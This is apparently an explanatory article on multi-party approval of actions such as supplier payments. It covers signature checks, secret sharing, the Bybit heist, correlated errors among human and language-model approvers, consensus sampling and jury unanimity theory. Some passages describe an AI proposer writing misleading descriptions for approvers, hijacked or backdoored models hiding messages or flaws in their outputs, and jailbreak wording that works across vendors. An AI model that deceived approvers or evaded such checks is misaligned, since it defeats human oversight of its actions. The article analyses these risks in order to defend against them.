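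The experiment also did not test several people approving one action. It supports the narrower point that a genuine approval can still permit the wrong action if the system does not check what runs or how often. The two percentages for reuse come from a small group of cases, so they matter less than the flaw itself. Anyone can check their own system for the flaw by trying to use one approval twice.

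### Schrock's conditions for several approvers

With several approvers, the gate has to check the set of approvals as well as each one. Schrock's draft on multi-party approval lists the checks a set must pass, which fall into seven groups:

| Group | What the draft requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The policy is well formed and every signature matches the approver's registered key | Grace's signature is damaged |
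| Same action | Every signed statement contains this action's digest | The budget owner approved €24,000 |
| Eligibility | Every approver is on the policy's list in the role they claim | A sales manager signs as treasury officer |
| Distinctness | The approvers are different people with different keys, and none is the proposer | Frank signs in both roles |
| Count | There are at least as many approvals as the policy requires | Only Frank has signed |
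| Order | If the policy sets an order, the approvals follow it | Grace signs before Frank when the policy puts him first |
| Time window | Every approval falls within a set period of the first, fifteen minutes by default | Grace signs an hour after Frank |

The draft covers only people's approvals, so the gate would have to check the supplier payment's sanctions result separately. The time window limits how long an incomplete set of approvals stays useful to an attacker, who might otherwise have days to deceive or coerce the remaining approver. An approver who is in a meeting could miss a fifteen-minute window, but a company can choose a longer one.

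If these checks apply to every signature in the set, an extra approval can make a valid set fail, which a monotone rule should never allow. Suppose any two of three treasury officers are enough, and X and Y approve within a minute of each other. If Z approves an hour later and the gate receives all three approvals, the set fails because Z's is outside the window. Schrock's draft avoids this by testing each approval as it arrives and leaving unsuitable ones out of the set. The gate must then run all the checks again before release, because the collecting service may not have applied them honestly. If a company builds only the final check, one late or damaged signature can block a valid payment.

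The document is an *Internet-Draft*, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Version 04, dated 6 September 2026, is still one company's individual draft without IETF endorsement. Its list of checks usefully specifies what could go wrong, but it is not evidence that the industry has agreed on those checks.

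#### The ordering claim that failed

Some companies want approvals in a particular order, for example so that a senior manager signs only after the specialists have finished. Earlier versions of the draft claimed to prove this order by chaining the approvers' signed statements, with each statement containing a digest of the previous one.

But the digest covered only the text of the previous statement, not its signature. Software could prepare all the statements before anyone signed, and the approvers could then sign them in any order. The chain would look the same if the senior manager had signed first. Version 04 withdraws the claim and makes each approver sign a digest of the previous approval, including its signature. The next person can't sign that digest until the previous signature exists, so the new chain does show which approval depended on which.

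The new chain still does not show when anyone signed, or whether the senior manager looked at the earlier approvals. The ordinary version of the order check is weaker because it relies on the times written in the statements, and a dishonest service could write false times. Schrock says that nobody has formally proved the new chain correct. The draft forbids companies from relabeling old chains as new ones, since approvers would have to sign again to get the stronger property.

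#### Limits the draft admits

Schrock states that a complete set of approvals does not protect against collusion, one person who controls several registered identities, or someone who coerces all the required approvers at once. In each case the signatures would identify the registered approvers, which helps an investigation but does not stop the payment.

The checks also depend on the list that links each key to a person. If the service that collects approvals also controls this list, it can register its own key under Grace's name and produce a signature that passes every check. Schrock's draft on authorisation receipts therefore calls for the company to control the list, or for a second party to confirm each new entry. Three programs in different programming languages give the same results on the draft's test cases, but one team wrote all three, so an error in the team's understanding could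 appear in all of them.

### Combining key shares is not approval

Another technique that requires several people is *secret sharing*, which splits a secret such as a cryptographic key into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose a company wants any two of three treasury officers to be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. It chooses a straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

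y = 7 + 3x

Officer X receives 10, the value at x = 1. Officer Y receives 13, the value at x = 2, and Officer Z receives 16, the value at x = 3. Any two officers can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where its value is 7. One officer alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives no information about the secret. To require three people instead of two, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

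Requiring two of three shares to recover a key prevents one officer from using it alone. But recovering the key shows only that two shares were present, not that two officers approved the action. A backup program might have copied both shares, or an officer might have lent one to a colleague. Schrock therefore forbids anyone to describe combining shares as approval under his draft unless each holder has also signed the specific action.

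Secret sharing also does not tie the key to one payment. Once two officers have recovered a key that can authorise bank transfers, whoever holds it can pay any supplier any amount, even if the officers met to approve €240,000 for one invoice. A company can combine secret sharing with signatures, using shares to protect the stored bank key and signatures to record what each person approved.

### When approvers sign something they were not shown

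In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in an attack that the FBI (2025) attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, by the security company NCC Group, puts the number of required signers at three or more. The signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet that held the money.

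The attackers had altered the web page that a separate company, Safe, provided for the signers to review transactions. They had not broken the signatures or stolen the signers' keys. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered code targeted only Bybit's wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers saw the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

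A digest would not have exposed this deception, because the signers all signed the same transaction and the wallet carried it out. Requiring five signers instead of three would have added little protection if the extra two had read the same false page.

Schrock calls this the most serious risk in his protocol. His draft on authorisation receipts requires the approver's software to produce the display from the exact record that the digest covers, never from a separate description. That rule would not stop attackers who can change the software, as they did at Bybit. For the most valuable actions, the draft therefore also requires the important details to appear on a second screen that the approval service does not control. Schrock admits that without a display the approver can trust, there is no mathematical way to prove what the approver saw.

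Bybit's signers used hardware devices that hold signing keys and can display transaction details, which gave them something close to a second screen. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that the signers approved without checking the full details on the devices. This is compatible with Zhou's account, since the web page could have been convincing and the devices could still have revealed the difference. It is less clear how much the signers would have understood, because technical data on a small screen can be hard to interpret even when read in full.

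An AI agent that proposes an action can also write a misleading description of it. In tests with language models as approvers, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026) found that approval is weaker when the proposing agent writes the description.

For the supplier payment, the bank could use its own app to send the treasury officer the amount and full account number from the instruction it received. The officer also needs to compare that account number with a reliable source. An invoice supplied by the agent isn't reliable, but the officer can check the signed contract or call the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

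## How much several approvals reduce error

Requiring several approvals reduces error much more when the approvers make mistakes independently than when they all read the same false page, as Bybit's signers did.

Suppose three treasury officers each check whether an account belongs to the supplier. Each officer passes 10% of bad payments and rejects 5% of good ones. Assume for now that their errors are *independent*, meaning that one officer's mistake on a payment doesn't change the chance that another makes a mistake on it. A *false approval* permits a bad payment, and a *false rejection* refuses a good one.

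If all the officers must agree, a payment gets through only when every one of them passes it. When officer i passes a fraction bᵢ of bad payments and gᵢ of good ones, the error rates for n officers are:

False approval = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

False rejection = 1 − (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)

If all three officers must approve, the false approval rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the false rejection rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If any two approvals are enough, the false approval rate is 2.8%, because a bad payment gets through when exactly two officers approve it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%).

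| Rule | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One officer working alone | 10% | 5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring any two of the three officers to approve a payment produces fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections than relying on one officer. Requiring all three makes false approvals much rarer, but produces nearly three times as many false rejections as relying on one officer, because any officer's mistake can block a good payment.

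### Which rule is best

The two columns are percentages of different things, and most companies receive far more good payment requests than bad ones. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are bad. On average, the three rules then produce these errors:

| Rule | Bad payments released | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Any two of three | 2.8 | 72 |
| Any one of three | 27.1 | 1 |

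Requiring all three approvals instead of any two stops 2.7 more bad payments but blocks 1,340 more good ones, or about 496 for each bad payment stopped. The stricter rule is worthwhile only if releasing a bad payment costs at least 496 times as much as blocking a good one. If releasing a bad payment costs €240,000, blocking a good one must cost less than about €480. It might cost less than that if the block only leads to a phone call and a second request, but it could easily cost more if a delivery is missed.

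The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived the general rule for organisations choosing projects. They combined the base rate and the costs of error into one number:

β = (share of bad projects × loss from accepting one) / (share of good projects × gain from accepting one)

Under their formula, with the officers' error rates, it is best to require all three approvals when β is above about 5.01, any two when it is between about 0.03 and 5.01, and only one when it is below 0.03. At extremely low values, checking isn't worthwhile. The best rule can change even if the approvers don't. If attackers begin to target the company and one request in ten is bad, requiring all three approvals becomes worthwhile when blocking a good payment costs less than about €5,300, instead of €480.

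Sah and Stiglitz also compared ways of organising the reviews. In a committee, every member evaluates every project. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes to the next level only if the level below approves it, so it needs everyone's approval. In a *polyarchy*, the organisation accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), used hierarchies and polyarchies to study how an organisation's structure affects its errors.

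A hierarchy, in which the three officers review a payment one after another, makes the same decisions as a committee that requires all three to approve, but with fewer reviews. A bad payment needs only 1.11 reviews on average, because the first officer usually stops it, while a good payment needs 2.85. The hierarchy therefore saves few reviews if nearly all payments are good, and the company has to wait for each review to finish before the next begins. The company can still benefit from putting an automated check that uses few resources first. The calculation assumes that later officers look just as carefully when they know that someone has already approved.

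Any-two is the best rule here over a wide range of β, which fits the conclusion of *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. The company can also reduce both errors at once by adding officers. Requiring approval from any four of seven independent officers gives a false-approval rate of about 0.3% and a false-rejection rate of about 0.02%.

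Sah and Stiglitz point out that without evaluation costs, an organisation could easily make perfect decisions. Sah (1991) compares this with an engineering theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable components. The theorem requires an infinite number of components, which would have an infinite cost. It also requires the components to fail independently, which is often the harder condition to meet.

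### Redundant and complementary checks

The three treasury officers all examine the same risk, so one can catch another's mistake. Their checks are *redundant*. The original approvers of the supplier payment perform *complementary checks*, in which each person examines a different risk and so none can replace another.

The 0.1% figure does not apply to complementary checks. Suppose each approver misses 10% of the problems in their own area and notices nothing outside it. If the invoice is genuine but the account belongs to a fraudster, only the treasury officer can stop the payment. The false-approval rate for this fraud is therefore 10%, even though the payment needs three approvals. The false-rejection rate is still 14.3%, because any of the three can block a good payment by mistake.

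Accepting any two of these three approvals would raise that rate from 10% to 100%, because the budget owner and the sanctions check would both approve the payment every time.

To make this fraud harder, the company needs more people checking the account, so it could require approval from the budget owner, the sanctions check and any two of three treasury officers. If the officers' errors are independent, false approval of a wrong account falls from 10% to 2.8%. False rejection of good payments also falls, from 14.3% to 10.4%, because one treasury officer's mistake can no longer block them.

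In practice, approvers' checks overlap a little. A budget owner who knows the supplier, for example, might wonder why its bank is suddenly in another country. But a company assessing its protection should count approvers separately for each thing that could go wrong, because a payment with five signatures may have only one person checking the account number.

### When one cause deceives everyone

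A *common cause* is one fault or deception that makes several approvers err together. Suppose 5% of bad payments come with a forgery good enough to deceive all three treasury officers. Each officer still passes 10% of bad payments overall, so each must pass about 5.3% of those without such a forgery:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10

The false-approval rate when all three must agree is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

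The false approval rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%, even though each officer is as accurate as before. Requiring three approvals now only halves the error rate of a single officer, and adding more officers cannot bring it below 5%. A company that tests its officers separately will not discover this, because each still has a 10% error rate. It has to test them on the same bad payments and count how often all of them approve.

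The common cause also changes which rule is best. Requiring any two approvals now lets through 5.8% of bad payments, so requiring all three stops less than one percentage point more. If the officers still reject good payments independently, requiring all three is worthwhile only if β exceeds about 18, compared with 5 without the common cause. If they also tend to reject the same good payments, requiring all three blocks fewer good payments than the earlier figures suggest.

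#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, engineers run several versions of a program and take a majority vote on the output. This could greatly improve reliability if programmers who worked separately made independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, with a different set for every program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults. Twenty-seven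 programs entered the experiment, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. Their statistical test implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as expected. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

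Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Similarly, a convincing forgery is hard for every treasury officer to detect, even if the officers never speak to one another.

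The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused them of making inaccurate statements. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that multiple versions can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI models that write and test software, reports a recent example in which a majority vote among three versions written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

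### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using AI models from different companies as approvers may make their errors more independent, but the models can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

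These figures do not translate directly into an error rate for approvals, because an approver has only two possible answers, so two approvers who both misjudge a payment always give the same wrong one. The important number for approvals is how often several models are wrong about the same action.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured something closer to this. They studied language models as *judges*, which choose the better of two responses to a prompt. For each pair of judges, they calculated the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. They then used the average correlation to estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

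Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the forgery example, the correlation between any two officers' errors on bad payments is about 0.47, so the three officers are worth about 1.5. Hossain and colleagues found an even higher correlation among three leading models from different companies. The following results are for 400 pairs of responses from a standard test called RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
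|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small, freely downloadable models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models were all wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models. The effective number describes how much information the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict a panel's accuracy. A company also cannot get a false-approval rate by putting 1.4 into the multiplication formula.

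Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, which is their "effective number". All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People often disagree about these questions, and Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But human annotators' errors on the same items overlapped less, with an effective number of 5.8.

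Mathematics problems usually have less ambiguous answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. That estimate is quite uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and the models may have failed in different ways. Still, no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those problems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some errors to remain. If every pair of models has the same correlation, the error rate can level off above zero as more models are added.

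#### What this means for a panel of AI approvers

Most of these studies use a majority vote, in which a lone correct model is outvoted, whereas under a concurrence requirement it could block the action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so requiring all 15 to agree would have exposed nearly every error.

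In Kohli's results, all nine judges gave the same answer on only 319 of the 1,000 items. Those unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority vote on all the items. If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure for unanimous answers would have been 99.99%. A gate that required unanimity would have blocked the other 681 items.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing leading models with small ones gives more independent information, because the two groups share few errors. Such a mix is harder to use when every approver has a veto. If a small model wrongly refuses a third of good payments, adding it as a fourth approver raises the false-rejection rate from 14.3% to about 43%. The company could instead have a person review any payment the small model objects to.

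*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that having different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, since vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. It also warns that all the models can be vulnerable to the same kind of malicious input. A different kind of check, such as comparing the account number with a signed contract held outside the agent's control, may add more than another model reading the same invoice.

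An approver also catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same ones as the proposer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. An AI approver may therefore be most likely to miss mistakes made by agents similar to itself.

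To measure how often all the models approve a bad payment, a company can submit test payments that it knows are bad and count how many the whole panel approves. If the panel approves none of 59 representative tests, the company can be 95% confident that the joint false-approval rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests without a false approval. Even that result would not cover an attacker who keeps revising a forgery until all the models accept it.

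### Consensus sampling

Several models can also produce an action together, instead of judging one that someone else proposed. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that releases an output only if enough models could plausibly have written it. The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible output. An output with a secret message or a security flaw hidden in it may look harmless, but the model that hid it gives that output a much higher probability than honest models do.

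The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It then works as follows:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have produced this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s *lowest* of these figures divided by the average of all k.
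4. If it is not accepted, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain and release nothing.

Suppose three models fill in a supplier's account number, and an attacker has hijacked one of them. The hijacked model gives the fraudster's account a probability of 0.99, while the other two each give it 0.001. With s = 2, the average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.001 and the average of all three is about 0.33, so the method accepts the fraudster's account only about 0.3% of the time when the hijacked model proposes it. The other two models each give the correct account a probability of 0.95 and the hijacked one gives it 0.01, so the method accepts that account about 75% of the time when it is proposed.

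Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. With four rounds, the chance of releasing the fraudster's account is at most 4 × 0.001, or 0.4%. Choosing one model at random would release it about a third of the time. The proof doesn't require the models' errors to be independent, and it works for any definition of an unsafe output. But the guarantee is much weaker than the multiplication formula, because it only keeps the risk close to that of the safe models rather than reducing it further. If those models share a flaw that gives each a 5% chance of an unsafe output, the limit with four rounds is 20%.

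Setting s to 1 comes closest to a concurrence requirement. Acceptance then depends only on the lowest probability, so any model can block an output by giving it zero probability. The safety guarantee still holds, but a hijacked model can make the system abstain every time.

To limit abstentions, the method needs most of the models to be safe, and the safe ones must often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or 35% for ten rounds. More rounds reduce abstentions but loosen the safety guarantee. Safe models naturally overlap on a yes-or-no decision or a short factual answer such as an account number, but they may overlap very little on long texts because the same message can be worded in so many ways.

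Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 attempts, and with four rounds it never abstained. The researchers describe the test as deliberately simple, and 30 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 12%.

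The method depends most on the assumption that enough models are safe, and it gives no way to check this. If every model is unsafe for a particular request, the output will be unsafe too. The method therefore protects better against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models. It protects less against wording that bypasses safety training, because the same wording often works on models from different companies.

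### When unanimity is itself suspicious

When approvers are independent, each further approval strengthens the evidence that an action is good. This may not hold if the approvals could share a common cause. In ancient Jewish law, a Sanhedrin of 23 judges tried most capital cases, and according to the Talmud, if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The reason given in the Talmud is that a court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. The medieval scholar Maimonides took the rule to apply when all the judges were against the defendant from the start of the case, so that nobody argued the other side.

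In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) give a statistical reason for the rule. They consider witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. A witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups, the procedure is flawed, for example because the suspect stands out from everyone else. Witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

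If half of suspects are guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. The probability falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten. Ten ordinary witnesses would almost never all identify a suspect, even a guilty one, so a flawed line-up becomes a likely explanation of their agreement. Gunn and colleagues found a similar pattern for the Sanhedrin's 23 judges, but they had to assume that error rates from studies of modern juries applied and that the judges' votes were independent in a fair trial.

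In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan of the London School of Economics treats the same rule as a defence against deliberate interference. In his model, a ruler or powerful litigant may have captured the court, and a captured court always convicts unanimously. If the 23 judges of a free court are each right 75% of the time and the chance of capture is 1%, a unanimous conviction is only about 1.13 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, so it is almost no evidence of guilt. A single vote to acquit would show that the court was free, which would make the other 22 votes very strong evidence of guilt.

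This conclusion depends on a captor who controls every vote. A captor who knew the rule could tell one judge to dissent. Dewan argues that captors who control all but one seat face higher costs to obtain any verdict other than a unanimous one. An attacker who controls the software of 23 AI approvers would probably find it much easier to fake a dissent.

A gate cannot copy the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimity, because it requires every officer to approve. Unanimity is also less surprising for payments than for witnesses, since three treasury officers who each pass 95% of good payments will all approve about 86% of them. But adding approvals can still weaken the evidence that a payment is good if 5% of bad payments carry a forgery that deceives everyone. One approval is 9.5 times as likely for a good payment as for a bad one. The ratio rises to 17.1 with two approvals and stays there with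 three. With ten it falls to 12, because ten officers all pass only about 60% of good payments, while the forgery still deceives every one of them.

The company can learn more from a series of decisions than from one. If the officers' errors on good payments are independent, 30 unanimous approvals in a row should happen only about 1% of the time. A run that long might mean the officers have become more accurate, they all rely on the same faulty record, or they have stopped checking payments. Submitting a test payment with a wrong account number would help distinguish these explanations.

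## How approvers behave when all must agree

Multiplying error rates assumes that an approver gives the same answer alone as on a panel of twelve. People who know that everyone must agree may answer differently. They may treat the others' approval as evidence that the action is safe, or leave the checking to the others.

### Approving against one's own evidence

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. If we apply the model to payments, convicting means approving and an innocent defendant is a bad payment, so convicting the innocent is a false approval and acquitting the guilty is a false rejection.

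Suppose three treasury officers check the same account number. Half of all payments are bad, and each officer's evidence is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others'. The officers all want to release a payment only if it is at least 70% likely to be good. They answer at the same time, without talking to one another.

Grace's evidence suggests that the account is wrong. On that evidence alone, the payment has a 20% chance of being good, so she would refuse it. But her answer matters only if the other two officers approve, because otherwise the payment is blocked, so she should decide as if both had approved. If they answered honestly, two pieces of evidence support the payment and hers opposes it. Hers cancels one of theirs, and the remaining one makes the payment 80% likely to be good. That is above 70%, so Grace does better by approving the payment, even though her own evidence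 is against it.

These numbers come from a later survey of the theory, *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999). In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen described a juror who reasons this way as delegating the decision to the group. But the other officers can reason as Grace does. If they also approve against their own evidence, she can infer less from their approvals than she assumed.

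### When honest answers are stable

Honest voting is a *Nash equilibrium* if no approver can do better by changing their own answer while everyone else stays honest. Whether this holds depends on the number of approvers n, the accuracy p of their evidence, and the confidence q they require before releasing a payment.

When good and bad payments are equally common, the odds that a payment is good start at 1. Each favourable piece of evidence multiplies the odds by p/(1−p), which is 4 when p is 0.8, and each unfavourable piece divides them by the same amount. An approver whose answer matters knows that the other n − 1 have approved. If they are all honest:

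1. An approver with favourable evidence knows of n favourable pieces, and should approve if (p/(1−p))^n ≥ q/(1−q).
2. An approver with unfavourable evidence cancels one of the n − 1 favourable pieces, and should refuse if (p/(1−p))^(n−2) ≤ q/(1−q).

Honest voting is an equilibrium when both conditions hold. Turning the fractions upside down combines them into one line:

((1−p)/p)^n ≤ (1−q)/q ≤ ((1−p)/p)^(n−2)

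With evidence that is 80% accurate, honest voting is stable for these values of q:

| Approvers | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% to 94.1% |
| 3 | 80% to 98.5% |
| 4 | 94.1% to 99.6% |
| 12 | 99.9999% to 99.999994% |

Below the range, approvers have a reason to approve even when their own evidence is against it. Above it, even unanimous approval would not make them confident enough, so nobody should approve.

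The problem is much smaller for two or three approvers than for twelve. With two, Grace's unfavourable evidence cancels the other officer's favourable evidence, so she refuses unless she would release a payment that is as likely to be bad as good. If the officers require 90% confidence, a group of two or three can answer honestly, but a group of four cannot.

How confident an approver must be that a payment is good depends on the cost of each kind of error. If releasing a bad payment costs nine times as much as blocking a good one, it is worth releasing payments that are at least 90% likely to be good. Good payments are also much more common than bad ones, which gives an approver another reason to discount a warning.

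Take the three treasury officers who each pass 95% of good payments and 10% of bad ones, in a company where 1% of requests are bad. The odds that a request is good start at 99. Each of the other two approvals multiplies them by 9.5, and Grace's own unfavourable evidence divides them by 18:

99 × 9.5 × 9.5 ÷ 18 ≈ 496

Grace should therefore refuse only if releasing a bad payment costs at least 496 times as much as blocking a good one. Requiring all three approvals becomes better than requiring any two at the same ratio. The ratios match because both calculations concern a payment that two officers' evidence supports and the third officer's evidence opposes. If the officers share the company's view of the costs, they have a reason to ignore their own evidence only when the company's rule is stricter than those costs justify.

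### What happens with twelve approvers

When honest voting is not stable, the approvers in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model approve whenever their evidence is favourable, and sometimes when it is not. Let s be the probability that an approver approves despite unfavourable evidence. Each approver then passes a good payment with probability G and a bad one with probability B:

G = p + (1−p)s

B = (1−p) + ps

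An approver will sometimes approve and sometimes refuse on the same evidence only if the two answers are equally attractive. That happens when the payment's odds, given the approver's unfavourable evidence and everyone else's approval, exactly match the required confidence:

(G/B)^(n−1) × (1−p)/p = q/(1−q)

Writing r for B/G, the solution is:

r = [(1−q)(1−p) / (qp)]^(1/(n−1))

s = (rp − (1−p)) / (p − r(1−p))

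For twelve approvers with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, r is about 0.722 and s about 0.576, so each approver overrides unfavourable evidence more than half the time. A bad payment gets past any one of them with probability 0.661, and past all twelve with probability 0.661^12, or about 0.7%. If all twelve voted honestly, the probability of all twelve approving it would be 0.2^12, or about four in a billion.

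The next table gives the results for panels of different sizes when the approvers require 90% confidence:

| Approvers | False approval if all are honest | False approval in equilibrium | False rejection in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.36% | 57% |
| 12 | 0.0000004% | 0.69% | 65% |
| Very many | almost 0 | 0.84% | 70% |

Going from four approvers to twelve nearly doubles false approvals and blocks more good payments. The 1999 survey finds that a jury of twelve whose members require 90% confidence makes more errors of both kinds under unanimity than under a simple majority of seven. With p = 0.8, honest voting is stable under the majority rule, with error rates of about 0.4% for false approval and 1.9% for false rejection.

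Twelve approvers who each voted on their own evidence would block 93% of good payments, which would make them useless to most companies. Approvers who override their own evidence are partly making up for a rule that is too strict. A company should therefore not count on the tiny false-approval rate it gets by multiplying twelve error rates together.

The model also makes some odd predictions. According to the survey, if one approval out of twelve is enough, nobody ever approves. Because the other eleven always refuse, their refusals carry no information. That leaves each approver with only their own evidence, and even favourable evidence gives just 80% confidence, too little for them to approve. Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the work is an abstract mathematical model of incentives, "not a claim about how people actually reason", and that it doesn't justify abolishing unanimous verdicts.

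### Which approvers have this incentive

Grace's reasoning works only if the other approvers have evidence about the question that worries her. In the original supplier payment, approvals from the budget owner and the sanctions check give the treasury officer no information about the account number. If the officer's evidence makes that account only 20% likely to be right, it is still 20% likely after the others approve, and the officer should refuse.

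Approvers therefore have an incentive to override their own evidence mainly when checks are redundant. A company that needs redundant checks can still assign only a few people to each question.

An approver must also be able to reason about the rule for it to affect their decision. A program that compares names with a sanctions list returns the same result whether it is the only check or one of twelve. A language model might return a different result if its instructions mention that eleven other reviewers must also approve. A company can leave that information out and ask the model only whether the account number matches the contract.

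### Discussion, retrials and stronger evidence

The officers in the model can't compare what they know. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) allows jurors to communicate before they vote. It shows that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity keeps errors lower than any other rule.

Duggan and Martinelli (1998) explain in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* that one non-binding straw vote is enough to share everyone's evidence when each person's evidence simply points one way or the other. Suppose four officers who require 90% confidence hold a straw vote on a payment. If three favour it and one opposes it, the odds are 16 to 1 that the payment is good, or 94%, so all four approve, including the one who opposed it. If they split two against two, the odds are even and all four refuse.

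Compared with voting in silence, discussion cuts false rejections from 57% to 18% but raises false approvals from 0.36% to 2.7%. The officers treat a false approval as nine times as bad as a false rejection, and by that standard the discussion is well worth having. A company that required four approvals to prevent a rare disaster might disagree, because three favourable checks are now enough to obtain all four.

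Discussion also works less well when approvers want different things. A budget owner who needs the goods by Friday may accept more risk than the treasury officer, and so keep quiet about a discrepancy in the invoice. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) reports Coughlan's finding that full sharing is impossible in the standard model when members might still disagree after pooling their information. The paper's own model also represents how consistent the information is, which makes full sharing followed by honest voting possible in many such cases.

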